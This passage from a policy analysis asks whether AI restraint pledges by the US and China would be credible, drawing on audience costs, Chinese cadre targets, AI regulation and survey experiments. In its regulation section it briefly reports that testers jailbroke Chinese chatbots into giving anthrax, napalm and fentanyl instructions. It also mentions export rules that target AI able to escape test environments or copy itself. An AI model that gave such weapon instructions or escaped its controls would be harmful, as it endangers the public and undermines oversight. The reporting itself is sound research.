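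Party members with degrees, the respondents who most resemble the elite, were the most willing to complain to the government. About 16 per cent said they would, compared with 10 per cent of non-members. But Party members as a whole seemed less bothered by a broken threat, with an audience cost of 6 points against 11 for non-members. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the Party is the more demanding audience.

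Public disapproval can reach the leadership because the government monitors social media closely. Research that Li and Chen cite found that censors tolerated much criticism, even of leaders, but removed posts that might bring people together in protest. This lets the government hear complaints while making it harder for people to act on them. The research dates from 2013, however, and Li and Chen reported that internet policing had surged by the time they wrote.

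Li and Chen argue that an autocrat may still fear public opinion more than an elected leader does, because he could lose his freedom or his life if protesters overthrew him. In the illustrative model, suppose that he loses 200 if he is overthrown, ten times what an elected leader loses when voted out, and that a breach has an even chance of coming to light. If protests over an exposed breach would overthrow him 1 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 1. For the penalty to reach 5, the level that stopped an ambitious government from making a false pledge, the chance of overthrow would have to be 5 per cent, which is high for one broken promise about AI.

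A broken AI pledge might matter more if an accident followed it. People who had lost relatives or savings would have a grievance, and they could quote the government's own promise against it. Before any accident, knowing public opinion may help the leadership break a pledge as much as it pushes them to keep one. If monitoring showed that people disliked a planned retreat, the government could postpone it, but it would probably be easier to change the television coverage first and then go ahead.

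## Bureaucratic targets and law in China

A Chinese AI pledge might hold even if nobody in China would punish Xi for breaking it. The state can turn a leader's promise into targets that officials' careers depend on, and into rules that determine which products companies may sell. But these targets and rules apply to provinces and companies, and a rival country needs to know whether they also restrain the central leadership that issued them.

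### From a Party document to an official's career

The Party's Central Committee first approves a goal in general terms. The State Council, China's cabinet, works it into a five-year plan, and the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, approves the plan. EUCLERA's English translation of the plan for 2026 to 2030, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, opens by stating that the plan follows the Central Committee's recommendations. If a plan contains a numerical target, ministries divide it among the provinces, which divide their shares among cities and counties.

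The last stage is cadre evaluation, the Party's system of scoring officials against targets. Local leaders sign contracts with the level above, which scores them every year and uses the scores in deciding promotions and bonuses. In a 1999 study of rural China, Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li found that officials enforced unpopular policies such as birth control while neglecting popular ones such as limits on local fees. One reason was that superiors could easily count births and taxes. Some targets also carry a veto, so an official who misses one cannot make up for it by meeting others.

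Suppose superiors score a mayor out of 100, with 30 points for growth and 5 for AI safety. A careless AI company wants to move to the city, and its arrival would add 6 points for growth and subtract 3 for safety. The mayor would gain a net 3 points by welcoming the company. If AI safety carried a veto, the mayor would have to turn the company away or make it operate more safely.

A plan also directs money. Ministries and provinces use it to justify new laboratories, testing centres and staff, and the people who work there then have a stake in the plan's goal. These employees could slow a reversal by arguing against it or by applying the old rules until someone told them to stop.

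Nobody scores the Politburo against bureaucratic targets. In March 2026 the NPC passed a law on how the government makes and carries out five-year plans. According to NPC Observer (2026), the law codifies the Party's authority over planning in detail. It might instead have given the legislature more control over the plans. The law clarifies who may change a plan but doesn't make it harder for them to do so.

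### What happened to the energy targets

China's limits on energy use, which have been part of five plans since 2006, are the best precedent for a restraint carried out through cadre evaluation. Energy intensity is the energy a country uses per unit of economic output, and carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of output.

China's plan for 2006 to 2010 required a cut of about 20 per cent in energy intensity. In 2007 the State Council made the target a veto item in provincial leaders' evaluations, meaning that missing it could override their other achievements. In 2010 some officials who were behind ordered factories to stop work, and Anping county in Hebei province cut the power to whole districts, including homes. The State Council then issued an emergency notice telling local governments to protect household supplies. The final national cut was 19.1 per cent, which the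 government treated as a success. It assessed Xinjiang separately and announced that every other province had met its target.

Something similar happened in August 2021, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's planning agency, gave nine provinces a red warning for rising energy intensity and suspended approval of energy-intensive projects there. Guangdong, Jiangsu and other provinces rationed power to factories. A coal shortage made the power shortages worse and was the main reason households in the north-east lost power.

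This time the central government changed the target. In December 2021 it stopped counting new renewable energy, and fuel that factories use as a raw material, towards the limits on energy use. In March 2022 the premier set no energy-intensity target for the year and said that the government would judge progress over the whole five years, with "appropriate flexibility". There were good reasons for these changes, since a limit on energy use makes little sense for wind power, but they also helped provinces that were behind on their targets.

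The costs of enforcement fell on factories, their workers, some households and the local officials who had to choose between growth and a good score. No central leader is known to have lost office because China missed an energy target.

China has also used these targets to carry out an international promise. Before the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, it pledged to cut carbon intensity by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. It wrote carbon targets into the next two plans and reported a cut of 48.4 per cent. This is encouraging for an AI pledge, although many analysts had thought China would cut nearly as much as it promised anyway.

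A later promise, to cut carbon intensity by more than 65 per cent between 2005 and 2030, is harder to keep. The plan for 2021 to 2025 required a cut of 18 per cent. Lauri Myllyvirta, of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, estimated that China achieved about 12 per cent. The new plan's review of those five years gives figures for air quality, forests and clean rivers, but none for carbon or energy intensity. It says China accomplished the previous plan's principal objectives "with success".

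IEA's *15th Five Year Plan* (2026) lists 2030 targets of further cuts of 17 per cent in carbon intensity and 10 per cent in energy intensity. The new carbon target would bring the total cut in carbon intensity since 2005 to almost exactly 65 per cent if China had achieved the full 18 per cent, but to only about 62 per cent if it had achieved 12. In the latter case, the central government could meet its new domestic target and still miss its international one.

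The energy targets have lasted for twenty years, and China uses far less energy per unit of output than it did in 2006. A rival could reasonably have expected the general direction to continue, but would have been unwise to rely on China meeting a particular number in a particular year. An AI pledge may depend on that kind of precise compliance. A country that misses an energy target by a tenth has still made most of the saving, while one training run above an agreed size could produce the dangerous model the limit was meant to prevent.

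### How far AI safety has travelled

AI safety has now moved part of the way from a goal in Party documents to a target that affects officials' careers. Nine months after the Central Committee's July 2024 decision, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought risks as well as opportunities, and called for ways to monitor the risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

The five-year plan of March 2026 repeated much of this. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), in the newsletter AI Safety in China, examines all 30 of the plan's references to AI. They include stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments and "full AI lifecycle risk management". The previous plan referred only briefly to innovation in AI safety technology, so AI safety now has a clearly higher priority. But the only specific risks listed in the new plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches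 of privacy. It does not list loss of control over AI or the use of AI to build weapons.

As the newsletter describes them, these measures are general mechanisms with no numerical target that a ministry could divide among provinces or a province could miss. AI safety therefore lacks the kind of target that led officials in Hebei to turn off the lights.

China's State Council wants AI to reach 70 per cent penetration of the economy and society by 2027, and the head of the National Development and Reform Commission expects AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Ambitious officials can show progress towards these figures. The State Council's plan also encourages work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), including "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, expects provincial governments to put growth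 ahead of AI safety, as many put it ahead of environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s.

Later documents add detail but no target. Zhou Yifei (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险*, reports on an NDRC press conference on 3 November 2026, at which the official Wang Ruomeng set out the government's plans for AI safety. Companies would disclose risks promptly and report incidents themselves. The government would build "sandboxes", where companies can test products under lighter rules, and reduce compliance costs. It would also review AI rules periodically and adjust any that no longer suited the technology. Periodic review is sensible for a field that changes so fast, but it also means that Beijing could describe the removal of a limit as a routine update.

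A measurable target may become possible soon. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have started building a standard safety test for large models, which covers concerns such as data leaks and false answers. Superiors could then score a province on how many of its companies' models passed. A target for reducing AI incidents, however, would reward officials for hiding them, which would defeat the purpose of asking companies to report them.

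### What the AI rules restrain

Companies face much firmer obligations than officials do. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world. He counts more than half a dozen binding national ones since 2021.

The most important rules are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Before a company releases a model to the Chinese public, it must register the model with the government and test it. The tests include thousands of questions on subjects such as age discrimination and "incitement to subvert state power", and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably. Companies must also screen their training data. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses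 of AI.

| Instrument | What it restrains | Who can change it | How quickly it came into being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | Release to the public of models that have not passed content and security tests | Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration | Draft in April 2023, in force that August |
| Labelling measures | AI-generated text, images, sound and video without a label | Four agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration | Draft in September 2024, in force a year later |
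| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Nothing specific in AI; tells the state to support AI and strengthen safety supervision | The NPC's Standing Committee | First reading in September 2025, passed that October |
| Rules on human-like AI services | Companion chatbots that encourage dependence or harm children | The agencies that issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration | Draft in December 2025, in force in July 2026 |
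| Comprehensive AI law | Nothing yet | The NPC or its Standing Committee | On the State Council's agenda in 2023, still not passed |

Three of these five are administrative rules, which the agencies can replace without asking the legislature, so a pledge made in this form is easy to break. A statute may not be much safer. The Standing Committee passed the amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in less than two months. It meets about every two months and has never rejected a bill that Xi is known to have wanted.

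Chinese law also gives outsiders little chance to object. A company can sue an agency that treats it unlawfully, but it is unlikely to sue over a rule that has become more lenient. Since 2017, state prosecutors have been able to sue agencies for failing to protect the public in fields such as pollution and food safety. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) lists a law on such cases among the year's projects. If that law covered AI, a prosecutor might sue a provincial regulator that ignored dangerous models. Prosecutors could not sue the Politburo for changing the policy, because they answer to the Party.

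### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The registration system would be much more useful to a rival if it limited what companies build. Sheehan describes its first aim as keeping AI from disrupting censorship. A model can censor discussion of Tiananmen Square and still help someone make a weapon. Testers at the China Media Project quickly got instructions for making anthrax, napalm and fentanyl from a leading DeepSeek model and an Alibaba model, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. They published their results in 2025, so newer models may do better, but both companies were already subject to the 2023 rules.

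The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public, so a rival worried about a secret programme also learns almost nothing from the number of chatbots Beijing has approved.

The government is beginning to extend its controls beyond content. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) describes how regulators have reused registration, testing and technical standards for labels, companion chatbots and, most recently, AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, covering agents and open-source models. Colville quotes an official commentary on an earlier version, which said the framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand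 abroad. Regulators who wrote safety rules for that reason might not keep them if they became expensive.

The clearest Chinese limits on dangerous capabilities appear in draft export rules. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is good at hacking, escaping from test environments and copying itself. A company would need a licence to export an advanced model that met any one of several conditions, such as having at least 2 trillion parameters or using at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

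A commerce ministry spokesperson said that China's draft export controls on AI would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But the controls would not stop a Chinese company from building a self-copying model and using it in China, so they are not a restraint pledge. Some of the reasons for them are commercial and strategic. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, and open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences.

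The draft shows that Chinese officials can write precise technical limits. If they published a rule that no company may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, anyone could check it against what later became known of a company's work. The draft also shows how quickly officials can introduce such a limit. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the ministries allowed a month for comments and required exporters to register immediately, which they had never done with an earlier draft. The two ministries could presumably raise a threshold just as quickly.

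### The law that has not arrived

A comprehensive AI law might be a firmer commitment, since repealing it would take a public vote of the legislature. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2025. More than thirty NPC delegates had signed proposals for such a law. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of it in the legislative committees' reports for that year.

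In 2026 the government and the legislature described their plans for AI legislation differently. In March the NPC's Standing Committee promised to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). In May the State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, according to National Law Review, and Wang made a similar promise for the NDRC in November. Xinhua's summary of the two legislative plans for 2026 names laws on road traffic, teachers and childcare, but none on AI.

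The NDRC's involvement may mean that work on the law has resumed. It may also influence the law's purpose, because the NDRC is responsible for growth and wants to keep compliance costs low. A law that promoted data sharing, set out companies' liability and mentioned safety in general terms would fulfil the promise to legislate without setting any limit that a future leader might want to break.

The Chinese government has suffered little political damage from the delay, much as Labour suffered little from the missing bill in Britain. But British ministers had to answer MPs' questions about their promise, while Chinese officials have been able to change the wording from one annual plan to the next with hardly any public explanation.

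### Swings between severity and leniency

The legal scholar Angela Zhang would not expect any Chinese technology rule to bind the top leadership for long. In *High Wire* (2024), she describes regulation as a pyramid, with the leaders at the top, the agencies below them and the companies at the bottom. Regulators hesitate to act while the leaders favour an industry, and problems build up. When the leaders turn against it, regulators compete to look zealous and go too far. The damage eventually alarms the leaders, who signal the agencies to relax.

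Her main evidence is the campaign against internet companies. For years, regulators let them grow with little interference. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. The government also investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, limited video games, and banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects. By April 2022 the economy was weakening, and the Politburo promised to support the same companies.

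Zhang applies this account to AI in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow. She warns that this leniency could leave regulators too slow to prevent an accident. If her model is right, an accident would bring a severe crackdown, which would ease once it had done enough damage to growth. A rival might mistake the crackdown for lasting restraint.

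The history of the 2023 measures gives Zhang some support. The April draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate. The final version required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data's quality, and exempted models that they did not offer to the public. China was then trying to catch up with ChatGPT while its economy recovered from the pandemic.

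Sheehan puts more weight on continuity. Regulators have added rules almost every year since 2021, each building on earlier ones. They have learned how the technology works through years of meetings with companies, and this knowledge has made enforcement quicker and more reasonable. An agency with experienced staff and working procedures is likely to keep regulating even when the top leadership is not paying attention. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stronger enforcement this year, particularly of the labelling rules, and Mills reports penalties for popular apps including Jianying, a video editor.

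The two accounts are partly about different things, since rules can accumulate steadily while the government enforces them harshly one year and leniently the next. Sheehan also sees a cycle. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie paper, he and Scott Singer argue that China's leaders have tightened control when they felt technologically and economically strong, and loosened it in favor of growth when they feared falling behind.

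Events in 2026 do not clearly favour either side. Sheehan thinks American companies regained some of their lead over the past year. That might have been expected to make China's leaders loosen the rules, but they tightened them. However, Chinese companies also released strong models over the summer, which may have given the leaders confidence. A better test would be a period in which Beijing plainly felt it was losing.

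Even the steadiest rules may have lasted because keeping them took little sacrifice. According to Sheehan, Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones while obeying them. The Party also wants to control political content for its own survival, regardless of any promise. In the illustrative model, these rules have a low G, meaning a small gain from breaking them. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a limit on training that threatened to leave Chinese companies years behind.

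### Experts and companies with something to defend

Rules can give companies and experts a reason to defend them. A company that has paid for testing may want its competitors to pay too, and an expert who has advised the government on safety would lose influence if the government lost interest in the subject. Two recent developments might create such defenders.

The first is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which experts set up in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that it includes influential people, such as Andrew Yao, former diplomat Fu Ying and State Council adviser Xue Lan. Some of them seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. They would be embarrassed if China abandoned a promise they had defended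 abroad, and they have the connections to complain privately.

The association itself has little power to resist the leadership. It mainly represents China in international discussions, and as of 2025 it did not test Chinese models or set requirements for companies. Its relationship with the government is unclear, and Singer and colleagues think that its loose structure leaves the Party more flexibility. A leader who wanted to ignore the British institute would have to overrule or close part of the state, whereas Xi could stop inviting the association's members to meetings. Several member institutions do run their own safety tests, some concerning dangerous chemicals, and an alarming result might change the leadership's mind by making AI look more dangerous, as with the scientists' warnings discussed earlier.

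Companies' own promises are the other possibility. In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that they promised to have testers look for severe threats, to be open about what their models can do, and to set up security teams. The commitments resemble those that Western companies made in Seoul that May, with the large omission of red lines, meaning levels of danger that a model should not cross. The Seoul signatories agreed to identify these levels and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer suggests that the Chinese government did not want to appear to be overregulating AI so soon after the campaign against internet companies.

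The commitments matter to this question because the Chinese government backs them. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised them, and a think tank belonging to the same ministry announced them. Companies therefore have a reason to comply as long as the ministry cares whether they do. But if Beijing decided to race, the ministry, which is best placed to hold companies to the commitments, would tell them to drop them. Few would resist, since the new policy would let them build faster and spend less on safety.

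The alliance's pledges may be more useful as a forecast of regulation. Its working groups drew up recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer credits this work with laying the foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the alliance produced a new pledge with red lines for dangerous capabilities, binding limits might follow within a few years.

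## What a rival government can see and believes

The Cuban missile crisis is a standard example of audience costs, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems hardly to have noticed them. On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the American navy would stop further weapons shipments. Fearon used the speech as an example in 1994. On his theory, Khrushchev should have seen that backing down would now do Kennedy too much political harm.

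Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, point to two historical studies that cast doubt on this. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that Khrushchev behaved as if he did not understand Kennedy's audience costs, and Marc Trachtenberg concluded in 2012 that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account. Kennedy was well aware of the domestic danger. His brother Robert later recalled that they had agreed Congress would have impeached the president if he had not acted, although much of Congress's anger would have been about the missiles, regardless of what Kennedy had said beforehand.

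One crisis cannot show that rivals always overlook audience costs. As Takei and colleagues note, an opponent that recognises a high audience cost should concede before a crisis begins. Historians who study crises may therefore mostly see those in which the opponent did not recognise the cost.

The Cuban missile crisis ended with two American assurances, which resemble a restraint pledge more than Kennedy's threat did. Kennedy publicly offered not to invade Cuba, and Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Because the second promise was secret, American voters could not have punished the president for breaking it, and many would have objected to his keeping it. Khrushchev accepted it anyway, though he may have had no better offer. The United States removed the missiles by April 1963, giving up little because they were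 nearly obsolete.

### Do foreigners expect a leader to pay?

In October 2025, Takei and colleagues tested whether foreigners recognise another country's audience costs. Their 1,404 American respondents read about a 2035 crisis in which a fictional Country A objected to an American military base in neighbouring Country B. A's leader threatened to remove the base by force in half the versions and made no threat in the other half. The United States said it would keep the base, and A did nothing.

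Country A was either a democracy or a dictatorship. The researchers also randomly varied its region, military strength, motives and interests, because people might otherwise picture a democracy as European and a dictatorship as Middle Eastern.

Respondents then guessed whether A's own people approved of how their leader had handled the situation. An empty threat reduced expected approval by 27.1 percentage points in a democracy and 30.0 in a dictatorship. Before learning how the crisis ended, respondents had also judged how likely A was to attack. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. Neither difference between democracies and dictatorships was statistically significant.

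Foreigners may still see a difference between democracies and dictatorships. A rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.579 gives a wide range for the true gap in approval, from respondents expecting a penalty about 7 points larger in a democracy to expecting one about 13 points larger in a dictatorship.

Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands effectively. However, they asked about approval, and people may disapprove of a dictator they cannot remove. Respondents did not find a dictator's threats less believable, as they might have if they had thought he was safe from punishment. But they could have believed him for other reasons, such as a general view that dictators are aggressive.

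The experiment also differs from an AI pledge in that A's leader backed down publicly, while a government could break its pledge in a secret laboratory. A's leader also backed down from a threat, and the experiments on citizens suggest that people mind this more than a broken promise of restraint.

It is uncertain whether officials would judge a foreign leader as these respondents did. Takei and colleagues cite an experiment on resolve in which members of the Israeli parliament responded much as the American public did, but they also cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs than on an adversary's signals. In an earlier experiment by Quek, determined senders were more willing to sink costs, but this did not make their threats more believable to recipients. A new American law may not change the mind of a Chinese official who has long thought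 that American voters don't care about foreign promises.

### Reputation costs abroad

A rival government that cannot judge another country's domestic politics can still look at whether that country has kept its past promises. Breaking a promise damages a country's reputation abroad even if no one at home would punish its leaders for it.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested whether a record of restraint makes an assurance more believable in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise on a crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China said it wanted peaceful relations afterwards. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more concessions.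 They also varied whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the region.

Keeping the earlier agreement made China's assurance 0.34 points more credible on a five-point scale, while military superiority made it about 0.18 points less credible. Respondents who read that China had kept the agreement were about 13 per cent less willing to resist its demand. They found China's threats no less believable, so a reputation for restraint apparently need not make a powerful country look weak.

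In the scenario where China pressed Vietnam for more, it broke an agreement but also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression. A later experiment separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 Americans read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

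This information reduced the share of respondents who found China's future commitments believable by 18 percentage points. The share fell by only 5 points for Japan, just short of statistical significance. Credibility on a four-point scale fell by 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan. Respondents apparently judged a rival more harshly than an ally, perhaps because a stronger Japan would help the United States.

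The penalty was less clear in respondents' answers about trust, support for the new policy and willingness to cooperate. Only three of eight comparisons showed a significant fall, and China did not clearly lose more than Japan. People may disbelieve another country's promises and still want to work with it where they share an interest. If the United States broke this AI promise, it could therefore expect Beijing to discount its next one, but it might not lose Beijing's cooperation on accidents that threatened both countries.

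The prospect of losing its reputation deters a government from breaking a promise only if it expects to need other countries' trust again. A government that thought AI was about to make it dominant might not care much whether others believed its next promise. The leader who breaks a promise may also have inherited a good reputation from a predecessor. As Cebul and colleagues describe, Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria in 1866, and worked to make Germany look like a restrained peacemaker. This reputation helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades, but his successors undermined it.

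Cebul and colleagues also discuss Libya. In 2003, before dismantling his nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received American assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. The United States intervened militarily against him in 2011, under a different president, and so arguably broke its word. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that Washington had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Barack Obama won re-election the following year, and the assurance to Gaddafi played no visible part in the campaign. A rival could conclude that American assurances may not survive a change of president and that American voters may not care if they are broken.

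### How others see American promises

Foreign publics seem to take American domestic politics into account. *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025) surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom in August 2024. Respondents imagined an American government in 2028, with the scenarios varying in which parties held power, how extreme the president was and how polarised the public was. They answered questions about that government in general and about its promise to protect allies and partners from nuclear threats.

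| What respondents read | Change in favourable views of the government | Change in belief that its nuclear promise was reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The public was highly polarised | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |
| The president was very partisan | −14.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Different parties held the presidency and Congress | −8.7 points | −4.0 points |

The president's party made no significant difference to either answer. Foreigners seem to have worried less about which party was in power than about how far apart the two parties were. Webley-Brown and Sukin cite Kenneth Schultz's explanation that allies of a polarised country expect its policy to change substantially when the other party wins, so they hesitate to make long-term plans that depend on it. One respondent mentioned the risk of "partisan reversals". The effects on belief in the nuclear promise were much smaller than those on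 general opinion, so some people evidently disliked a divided America but still believed it would protect its allies.

Divided government may affect a restraint pledge differently from a promise to protect an ally. Several respondents feared that a divided US government would be too slow to protect an ally, but keeping a legal limit on AI mainly requires leaving the law alone and enforcing it. Trump will face a Democratic Congress from January 2027, so Beijing should be less worried that Congress will repeal an AI law, though it also has less reason to expect Congress and the president to agree on a new one.

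The survey included nobody in China, and Webley-Brown and Sukin recommend studying American adversaries next. Beijing's public complaints suggest it has noticed the reversals. In a June 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused Washington of backtracking three times in trade talks. The second time was in May 2018, when the White House, under the same president, revived plans for tariffs ten days after a joint statement had seemed to put them on hold.

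The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. When it rejoined in 2021, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman compared it to a truant going back to class. Beijing benefits from making Washington look unreliable, so such remarks may exaggerate what Chinese leaders privately believe. But Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, and Chinese leaders could reasonably expect the next one to be short-lived even without a low opinion of America.

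Trump has offered Xi a more personal reassurance. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so even if Xi believes him, he can infer little from the remark about what Washington will do after that.

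### What outsiders can tell about Beijing

Washington can be more confident about who will lead China, but it knows much less about the people around that leader. In July 2023 China removed its foreign minister, Qin Gang, without explanation, a month after he was last seen in public. If a senior official lost his post for defending an AI pledge, foreigners might be just as unable to tell why, and might assume he was corrupt.

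Weeks's visibility condition requires foreigners to see that officials could remove their leader. In China they see Xi purging officials, and experts such as Cercius and Neil Thomas have disagreed about whether the purges are a sign of his weakness or his strength. A foreign government that cannot tell which would be rash to rely on the Party to hold him to a promise.

A pledge can be pointless if the rival underestimates the penalty for breaking it. Suppose Chinese officials would impose a penalty of 12 on Xi for a breach, but Washington thinks the penalty is only 2. Washington would not slow its own AI programme in return, so R would be zero, and even a fearful Chinese government would be better off not pledging. If Washington instead thought the penalty was 12 when it was only 2, an ambitious government could accept the reward and race anyway.

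Governments have an incentive to make rivals overestimate their domestic constraints. Chinese officials often say that a foreign government has hurt the feelings of the Chinese people, and American negotiators can say that Congress would never allow a concession. Beijing can check the American claim against votes, court rulings and polls, while Washington has little comparable evidence about the Politburo.

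A free press can show a rival that a government has little to fear from breaking its word, so openness does not always make a democracy's promise more believable. Anyone in Beijing can read that British voters hardly reacted when Labour failed to deliver its AI law, or that Americans care more about the cost of living than about AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to begin a dialogue on AI. They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November, according to Xinhua's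 *Urgent* (2026).

The two governments describe their dialogue in different terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while Xinhua's report calls it AI. The name may not matter much, but if the two governments published different versions of a restraint pledge, each public would judge its own leader by a different text.

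On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also wanted each side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

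At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI needed careful watching but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Neither leader's remarks committed his government to a specific limit on AI development at home.

The clearest commitment from Shenzhen concerns military use, so it is not a restraint pledge. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the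 talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide what counts as a major action.

Voters would struggle to recognise a breach of such an agreement, let alone punish one. Each government could say that its own operation was not "major", or that an officer who approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds was involved in the decision.

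The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether the session took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even a working incident channel would not reliably expose a broken AI pledge. A government that had lost control of a secret model would have to choose between warning its rival and hiding the model's existence. It might send a warning if the danger was great enough, but it would have no reason to report a breach that had caused no incident.

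### Mutual awareness instead of trust

Sheehan thinks the two countries can make progress without believing each other's pledges. In the approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks of its own AI because it thinks its security requires this, whatever the other does. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Talks would help each side learn better ways to make AI safe and see what precautions the other was taking. Without such information, he argues, each will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

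The exchanges could cover ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a country build these dangerous capabilities. Sheehan would share a technique that improved safety far more than capability, such as one that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Where the technical details were too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

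He accepts that American officials cannot take China's word that it is testing for a danger, but he thinks they can often tell from conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing is taking a particular risk seriously. Suppose also that a serious government's experts would give a convincing account of their work nine times in ten, and a careless government's experts four times in ten. A convincing account would raise Washington's estimate to 69 per cent, and a poor one would lower it to 14 per cent. Poor answers would be stronger evidence than good ones because experts can know how to test for a danger without influencing what their government builds.

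The approach largely avoids the first five premises. If a country makes no pledge, nobody has to define a breach, discover it, disapprove of it or punish it, and no penalty has to outweigh the temptation to commit one. A version of the sixth premise remains, because each side still needs to know how dangerous the other government thinks AI is, though not how angry that government's public would be about a broken promise.

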